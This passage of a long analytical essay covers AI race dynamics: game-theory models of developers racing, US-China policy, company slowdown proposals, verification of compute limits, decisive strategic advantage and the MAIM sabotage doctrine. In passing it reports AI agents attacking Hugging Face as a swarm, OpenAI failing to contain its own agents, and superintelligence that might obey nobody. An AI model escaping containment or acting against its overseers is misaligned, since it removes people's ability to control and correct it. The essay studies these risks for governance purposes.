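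Robert Trager and colleagues built later models that also include the trade-off between safety and speed and the danger from enmity. With Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, Trager found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that better safety methods may not reduce total risk, because developers can use them to go faster, just as drivers may speed up when they have better brakes. With Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park, he found that information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the other assumptions.

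*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold each other to a slower pace, which is a reason to want more information. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, teams choose once and can't make agreements, so they can't use evidence that a rival is keeping its word.

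In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants also responded to their rivals. They based their choices on the opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the results. We can't infer from a simple game how a company's board would behave, but the results are a reason to watch the developers in second and third place as closely as the leader.

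### An illustration with two developers

A smaller example with invented numbers shows how the value of coming second changes the game. Two developers compete for a prize of 100. Each can be careful or fast. The chance of a catastrophe, which leaves both with 0, is 5% if both are careful and 30% if either is fast. A lone fast developer always wins, and otherwise each wins half the time. The expected results for one developer are:

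| The loser gets | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| 50 | 71.25 | 70 | 35 | 52.5 |
| 100 | 95 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the loser gets nothing, being fast is better whether the rival is careful (70 against 47.5) or fast (35 against 0). This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers go fast and get 35 each, although they would each get 47.5 if both were careful. If the loser gets 100, being careful is never worse than being fast.

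In the middle case, it is stable for both developers to be careful and also for both to go fast. If its rival is careful, a developer gets 71.25 by being careful too and 70 by going fast. If its rival goes fast, it gets 35 by being careful and 52.5 by going fast. A developer would therefore have to be at least 93% sure that its rival will be careful before choosing to be careful itself. If the loser got 80, it would need to be only 31% sure. Two developers can both prefer a careful race and still have a fast one because neither is sure enough that the other will be careful.

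Developers' beliefs about the danger also affect whether they race. If the loser gets nothing and going fast carries a risk above 52.5%, a developer whose rival is careful does better by being careful too. So people who think AI is very dangerous should expect less racing from developers who agree with them.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that countries face a prisoner's dilemma at all. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race. In the example, this implies that 30% is too low and that 0 is too pessimistic for the loser. How well the loser would do depends on how much power the first country to reach AGI would gain.

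### Washington and Beijing

American officials have often described AI as a race. The Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, despite little evidence that China's government had such a programme.

People have also used the race to argue against safety rules. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a proposed AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). He was arguing for less safety because of a belief about the other side, as the definition of an arms race requires.

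American AI companies make a related argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Tarun Chhabra, also of Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Export controls are meant to slow China, not to cut safety at home, but they give Beijing a reason to expect the United States to use a lead against it.

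The evidence about China is more mixed. In its 2017 national plan, the government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. However, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. Its targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach over 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long described AGI as his aim.

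Chinese spending doesn't look like an all-out effort either. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or under $18 billion a year. Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies, nearly all of them American, to invest $770 billion in 2026. But export controls stop Chinese companies from buying all the chips they want, so they might spend more if they could.

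In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if there wasn't one, because it could lead governments to neglect safety, make cooperation look naive and start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the assumption, common in Washington, that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

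American officials had overstated the evidence that China was racing. This is less reassuring than it might seem, because the belief in a race has already affected policy. China now has to plan around US export controls even if it never meant to race.

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI. Axios reported that they agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted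 that no written statement from the talks included this point.

The United States and China had made a similar promise in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Such promises require little sacrifice, because neither government wanted to hand those decisions to AI. A commitment to delay a useful model would be much better evidence that the two sides can stop racing. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* called for this to be on the agenda in September, but neither country has announced any limit on how fast it develops AI.

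### Between companies

Companies have left clearer evidence of racing than governments have. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their safety measures depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

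Other episodes are harder to classify. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put off other projects and improve ChatGPT. Any company might do that when a competitor launches a better product. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, and outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from competition and how much from efficiency.

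By mid-2026, AI leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could slow down alone without falling behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The second point is not quite true, because OpenAI stopped some training twice without losing its place among the leaders, even though Anthropic did not stop. But the pauses were short, and they followed an embarrassing incident that OpenAI had to answer for anyway.

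Competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is his account of his own company's influence. The effect is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice or attract staff, but much less plausible for a six-month delay that would let a rival take the lead.

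*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a leading model today, so the number of dangerous competitors is much smaller than 72.

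The leading companies are in an arms race in the sense used here, though not one in which every company abandons all caution. The evidence that the two governments are in one is weaker, because most of it comes from the American side.

### Proposals to slow down together

If each company is going fast mainly because the others are, they should be willing to support a rule that slows everyone, and many of their leaders have. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development together, Quartz reported. A week later OpenAI called for an international organisation that could do this (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists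 Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signers.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for a slowdown now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

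1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some kinds of coordination between competitors may be illegal.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

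Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. In November Amodei proposed making that step law, along with "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He still rejects a full pause, and wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was pushing companies towards the worst outcomes, but objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning. A limit on everyone's speed helps whoever is ahead when it starts, which is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to set it. The objection gives less reason to doubt that the companies want a limit, because Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, both responded favourably.

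In November, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on training loss and other measurements. They would promise not to go past a given level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thought this urgent enough to publish OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors.

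Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected to relying on loss alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) discusses two of the problems he raised. Companies that could not lower their loss would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then leap ahead once the limit rose. The first problem is serious because reinforcement learning can greatly raise capability without lowering loss, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed.

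Loss also needs a common unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose one model splits a sentence into 10 tokens and another into 20, and both predict the whole sentence equally well. The second model's average loss per token is half as large, so it looks closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would solve this, as long as nobody had trained on that text.

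Another option is to limit what companies do with their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check. In their example, a company uses about two thirds of its computing power for research to make models more capable. Capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would leave the rest for customers and safety work, and they roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

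In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that pacing still has no agreed definition. He expects governments to try it soon and fears they will adopt a bad version if nobody has worked out a better one. Of the three proposals above, Amodei's speed limit would restrict AI's part in research, Pachocki's would restrict the resulting model, and Larsen and Dean's would restrict chips, so a company could obey any one of them and still move quickly.

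### AI 2040's verified slowdown

The most detailed plan is Plan A, a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that the AI Futures Project recommends in its scenario *AI 2040*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario assumes that the American government will act wisely, but that China will follow its own interests and cheat if it benefits from cheating. China might still agree because it also fears losing control of AI and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

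The plan depends on controlling chips. Because few companies design or make them, inspectors from both countries could track each new chip to a licensed data centre. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of these chips.

In the scenario, training would then continue under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, keep it in secure data centres, and spend years using it for alignment research. Companies would still train the models but would have to reveal nearly all their research except the model weights. Each country would also build new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so a country that broke the agreement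 would lose much of its computing power.

The plan slows AI less than it could, because the agreement might not last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make it easier to train a dangerous model in secret. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a much longer halt, which makes sense if one trusts the agreement to last and doubts that more capable AI would help with alignment.

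The missing 1.5% of chips could be enough for a hidden project to train good models. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had the equivalent of more than 12 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If China hypothetically owned a tenth of them, 1.5% of its chips would be about 18,000. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 similar chips. The plan therefore relies on a hidden project being too slow to catch up with everyone else. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but that figure depends on how far AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which nobody has measured well.

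The politics may be harder than the inspections. Axios' *First look* mentions a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo told Axios that the right policy was worth recommending even to people who would probably not listen.

### Whether rivals would cheat

The usual objection to all these plans is that China, or a less scrupulous company, would promise to slow down and then carry on in secret. The history of arms control gives reasons to take this seriously. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspections, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, but it ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

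Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical checks could let both countries slow down without trusting each other, as they did for nuclear weapons. Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some of it. In the earlier example of two developers, where the loser gets nothing, cheating is worth 70 if it succeeds, and keeping the agreement is worth 47.5. If inspectors catch a cheat in time and both developers then go fast, each gets 35. Cheating is then worth less than keeping the agreement once the chance of being caught is above 64%. If a cheat who is caught gets nothing, that threshold falls to 32%.

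Verification would have to focus on chips, because models are much harder to inspect. A United Nations (2025) science brief says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and names computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Inspectors can also count the chips in a data centre, but a researcher can hide a better algorithm on a laptop.

Even for chips, the methods need work. Dean and Larsen's supplement on auditing concludes that their basic disclosure scheme would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing power, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21% for capabilities research. That is 40% more than the rules allow, but less than a third of what the company in their example uses without a cap.

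The information needed to verify an agreement could make a race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading developer cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind, and an inspector's report might show that a rival is close. An agreement should therefore make it as easy as possible to check whether each side is keeping its promises while revealing as little as possible about how capable its models are. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had stayed under its cap without publishing what the company had trained.

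The United States could also slow its own companies without a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would slow China as well, because Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal. This would work only until they caught up, which Scher and colleagues expect to take about six months if the United States pauses alone. After that, Chinese developers would have to find the next advance themselves, but no treaty would stop them from trying.

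Preparation therefore has to start well before an agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment to monitor data centres would take one or two years to develop. Lifland and colleagues expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless developers slow down. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare the means of verification. If that work started in January 2027 and the 15% cap did delay full automation by a year, the equipment might be ready just in time or a year late.

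## What the first to arrive would gain

Rivals will find it easier to slow down together if coming second is bearable. Whether it is bearable depends on which of two very different advantages the winner would gain.

A commercial first-mover advantage is what a company gains by reaching the market early, such as customers, revenue and a well-known name. Its competitors stay in business and may win all of this back. A decisive strategic advantage would be enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", in Bostrom's words, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The holder might choose not to use this advantage, but nobody else could take it away.

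### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for winning in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. Lawfare quotes his claims that "the free world's very survival" is at stake and that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that can do the work of AI researchers arrives around 2027 and leads to superintelligence about a year later.
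2. Superintelligence fits a century of discoveries into a decade, and military research speeds up too.
3. At that pace, a lead of even a few months could make one country overwhelmingly stronger than the rest, as AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* summarises it.
4. China can compete, and it can steal what it doesn't invent.
5. The United States must therefore protect its laboratories and stay well ahead. A comfortable lead also makes AI safer, because the leader can spend part of it on alignment.

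Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead was the 1991 Gulf War. He estimated that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

Dario Amodei made a more guarded case in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in a data centre and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. If one country's military controlled them and no other country had anything similar, he thinks the result would resemble "a war between humans and mice". He sees no defence except comparable AI. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leader might become very hard to catch, so he wants to make sure it isn't an autocracy. He also worries that democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, could misuse such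 power, and he wants legal limits on both.

Amodei also argues that if the United States and its allies deny China chips and chipmaking tools, they will gain a buffer of a few years that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully. This works only if the lead is long, because a country three months ahead can spend less than three months on safety and still arrive first. In late 2026 the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American one, so Amodei's buffer will exist only if the chip shortage holds China's models back much more than it has so far.

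In the same essay he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind about slowing it.

Both men's arguments assume that the winner can control what it builds. If the first superintelligence obeys nobody, its builder is no better off than the countries that lost the race. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach lists control among the conditions for Aschenbrenner's plan, and thinks research on deceptive AI has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

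### How three months could become years

The value of a three-month lead depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose the leader's research starts to run ten times as fast while its rival continues at today's pace. Over the next three months, the leader makes 30 months of progress, measured at today's pace, and the rival makes three. The gap, which was three months at the start, becomes

3 + 30 − 3 = 30 months

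The rival has now reached the point where the leader sped up. If the rival speeds up in the same way, the gap stays at 30 months of today's progress, which takes three months at the new pace.

If a developer needs a five-year technological lead to overpower its rivals and is only three months ahead, its research has to run at 20 times the old pace. A 20-year lead, the low end of Aschenbrenner's range for the Gulf War, would require 80 times the old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was about twice the old pace, which makes a three-month lead worth six months of progress at the old pace.

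Rivals can narrow the gap by copying, by stealing, or by automating their own research with slightly older AI. The table keeps the leader at ten times today's pace and varies what the rival does:

| What the rival does during the three months | Gap at the end, in months of today's progress |
|---|---|
| Continues at today's pace | 30 |
| Works five times as fast | 18 |
| Works five times as fast, and after two months steals everything the leader has | 5 |
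| Steals everything on the last day | 0 |

A single complete theft can therefore matter more than a large speed-up. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without any publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model.

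Theft might also become harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AIs do all the research, no human will know the secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe or recruit. This assumes that the AIs can keep secrets and that their owners can contain them, but OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in July 2026.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could get far enough ahead to overpower its rivals even if takeoff lasted years. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough to do this since the industrial revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

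*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains a serious mistake in its author's earlier argument, which overlooked that leads measured in years shrink when everyone speeds up. Suppose the leader knows 300 things that its rival doesn't, and the rival learns 100 new things a year, mostly from public research. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's current level. If public research becomes ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months, even without spying. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secrets instead of 300.

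How much a lead is worth depends on whose research speeds up. If the leader's own secret research becomes ten times as fast, a three-month lead becomes worth 30 months of progress at today's pace. If shared research speeds up by the same factor, the lead shrinks to about nine days and is still worth only three months of progress at today's pace.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had told him that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but that he didn't expect a company to. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company gaining control of its government through lobbying and other means, rather than fighting it.

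### From better AI to military power

Bostrom compared takeoff with earlier technological races, in which the second country usually followed the first by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. With lags like these, a takeoff of days or weeks would probably be over before a second project began its own, while a takeoff of decades would probably include several projects. Davidson's simulation and *AI 2027* both suggest a takeoff lasting between a few months and a few years, which could involve one project or several.

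A project that finishes first still has to turn its technology into power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it had only about ten bombs in 1946, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet programme.

AI can speed up design more easily than construction and testing. Suppose a new missile defence takes six years to design and four to build and test. If AI makes the design work 20 times as fast, design takes under four months, but the whole project still takes over four years. A rival that started three months later and sped up in the same way would finish three months later. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5. Robots might eventually shorten these times, but building the robots would take time too.

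Cyberattacks avoid most of this delay because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A leader could probably use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat AISI's hardest test network, against a rival's data centres or power grid long before it could deploy a new missile defence.

Nuclear retaliation is the best reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive. To overpower a nuclear state safely, the leader has to stop nearly every warhead. Disabling 95% of a 600-warhead arsenal, roughly the size of China's, would leave 30 warheads. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney expects even an early superintelligence to struggle with this. Countries can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile at once would probably miss some.

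Amodei is less confident in nuclear deterrence, because AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. Nobody can say much about a lead of several decades, but for a lead of two or three years Delaney has the better argument, because the leader would have to build new equipment and could never rehearse the whole attack.

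### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. In a Forethought piece on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country's economy could become larger than all the others combined. Nuclear weapons would do little to prevent this, since a government can't credibly threaten nuclear war over a rival's rapid economic growth.

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one keeps the same share of their combined output. If growth keeps accelerating, the leader's share can grow even when the follower later takes the same path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries start with equal economies. The leader's first doubling takes a year, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The follower starts the same process a year later.

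| Doublings the leader has completed | Time since the leader started | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2 times |
| 5 | 3.4 years | 4 times |
| 10 | 4.5 years | 26 times |
| 13 | 4.7 years | 117 times |

After 13 doublings in under five years, the leader's economy is 8,000 times larger and produces over 99% of the two countries' combined output, although its head start was never more than a year. If limits on energy, materials or construction stopped the acceleration after five doublings, its advantage would be far smaller. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative. According to Forethought, he thinks the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

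The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The comparison is a reason to expect large gaps between countries. But several countries industrialised, and even Britain at the height of its empire could not have overpowered all the others combined.

Sytsma's model tries to separate a head start that fades from one that keeps growing. He calls the second outcome a "decisive economic advantage". Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies ideas and the leader's market fills up. If hardware is plentiful and the technology gap doesn't feed on itself, the gap still widens when

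β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens use. The two λs are the rates at which leads in technology and in use change on their own, and they are negative when the leads fade. If both leads fade at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the gap widens if β and ρ are both above 0.2.

The follower eventually caught up in only about 20% of Sytsma's simulations. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. These figures are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of rates Sytsma chose for the technology lead. He drew the rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five eighths of the runs he assumed that the lead feeds on itself, and those runs produced 96% of the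 hundredfold gaps. He also assumed that AGI can replace any human worker and stays under control.

His comparisons between runs are more useful. Extending the head start from three months to two years barely changed how often the follower caught up, though it made extreme gaps more common. When the technology lead was self-reinforcing, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. But the follower had to act early. If it waited until the leader's income was five times its own, even a strong campaign to restrict the leader's chips and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of these cases.

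### Threatening to sabotage the leader

If a government believed this, it might try to stop its rival before the gap opened. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to do so in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warn that research running ten times as fast could fit a decade of AI progress into a year. The leader might then gain "subnuclear dominance", meaning superiority in everything short of nuclear war, or a "strategic monopoly" that no rival could resist.

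To prevent this, each country would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country would start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres, which are hard to hide underground because they are so large and hot. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before the rival finishes its project, not in retaliation. The threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

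The plan requires countries to know how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that they can't observe this well enough. METR's experience supports the objection, since even with Anthropic's help it could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration. A foreign intelligence agency would have to rely on informants and stolen files. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most laboratories is so poor that spies can learn a great deal.

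But poor security also lets spies steal the models. Delaney notes that people who favour this form of deterrence should not want laboratories to adopt the strictest cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what the laboratories are doing and be able to disrupt it without missiles. Aschenbrenner wanted the strictest security, since theft would destroy the American lead.

Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that MAIM requires a level of progress that rivals can detect and stop in time. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research as the trigger. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, leaving no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give months or years.

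Even with months to react, a country might never see an obvious moment to act because, as Delaney points out, its rival could add chips and automation a little at a time. Anthropic gradually automated more of its own research during 2026, without announcing any step that a foreign government could have treated as the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja think that vague limits can still deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid.

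The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that a country with poor intelligence might attack too soon. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries a risk of war, and that clear warnings and gradual escalation would reduce that risk. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford was not persuaded by the original proposal.

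Delaney estimated how likely this is to happen if the United States leads and China is the one making threats:

- 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- 60% that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- 60% that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying these guesses gives about 25%. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten points gives 39%.

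MAIM is more convincing as a prediction than as a plan. A government that expects to lose everything will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But as a way to keep the peace, MAIM depends on nuclear powers correctly judging each other's AI research, which is difficult even for the companies doing it. Inspections would reduce the risk of misjudgment, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to accept them.

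### Early leaders in the market

Business history is weaker evidence, but it mostly suggests that early leads don't last. Google entered web search years after Yahoo and AltaVista and overtook both. In AI, OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot, but Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had matched its revenue by spring 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, a company with a tenth of its competitor's revenue catches up in a little over two years.

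Followers with cheaper models have also won customers. Chinese open-weight models, for example, are popular on OpenRouter. An 80,000 Hours interview with the policy researcher Anton Leicht includes a hypothetical in which American companies have only four months to sell an exclusive model before a free one undercuts it.

This is useful evidence about how quickly rivals can copy AI, but it may not carry over to strategic advantage. A company that loses customers can win them back with a better product, but a country that loses control of its government or its nuclear weapons may never regain it. Courts can stop a company from sabotaging its competitors' data centres, but no court could reliably stop a superpower. Companies have to sell their models to earn money, which lets competitors study and imitate them, whereas a government project could keep its best AI secret.

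Companies have also not yet sold anything like the AI that Aschenbrenner had in mind. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a narrow lead could be decisive if AI progresses to superintelligence, but that wide use of AI matters more if its abilities stay limited and uneven. Every model sold so far has had limited and uneven abilities, so customers' freedom to switch between models is weak evidence of whether a country could recover from losing a race to superintelligence.

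## One controlling project or many

If one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would control advanced AI whether or not anyone had planned that. Governments could also centralise AI on purpose, by merging the leading developers or by deciding what each may do. There are five main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who builds the most capable AI | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Several companies | Mostly the companies themselves |
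| Companies under state licence | Several companies | The government that grants the licences |
| One national project | A project run by or for one government | That government |
| One international project | A project that several governments own | The members, under their voting rules |
| A halt | Nobody | The countries that enforce the halt |

### MIRI's four scenarios

MIRI's governance agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sorts the future into four scenarios. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue with little interference. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold AI back by threatening each other's projects, much as in MAIM. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the means to stop dangerous AI work and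 later use them, perhaps for decades. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and they depend on MIRI's belief that nobody will soon know how to align superintelligence. But the case against a national project also rests on other risks. The United States would have to stay ahead, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any technical limits, keep control of the AI, turn its lead into lasting power, and prevent its own leaders from abusing that power. If each had an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance of all seven going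 well would be only 48%. At 80% each, it would be 21%.

Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be hard to arrange and is not a complete strategy. They leave open how development would restart, perhaps through one scientific project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. For now they mainly want governments to build the off switch, which people who oppose an immediate halt could also support.

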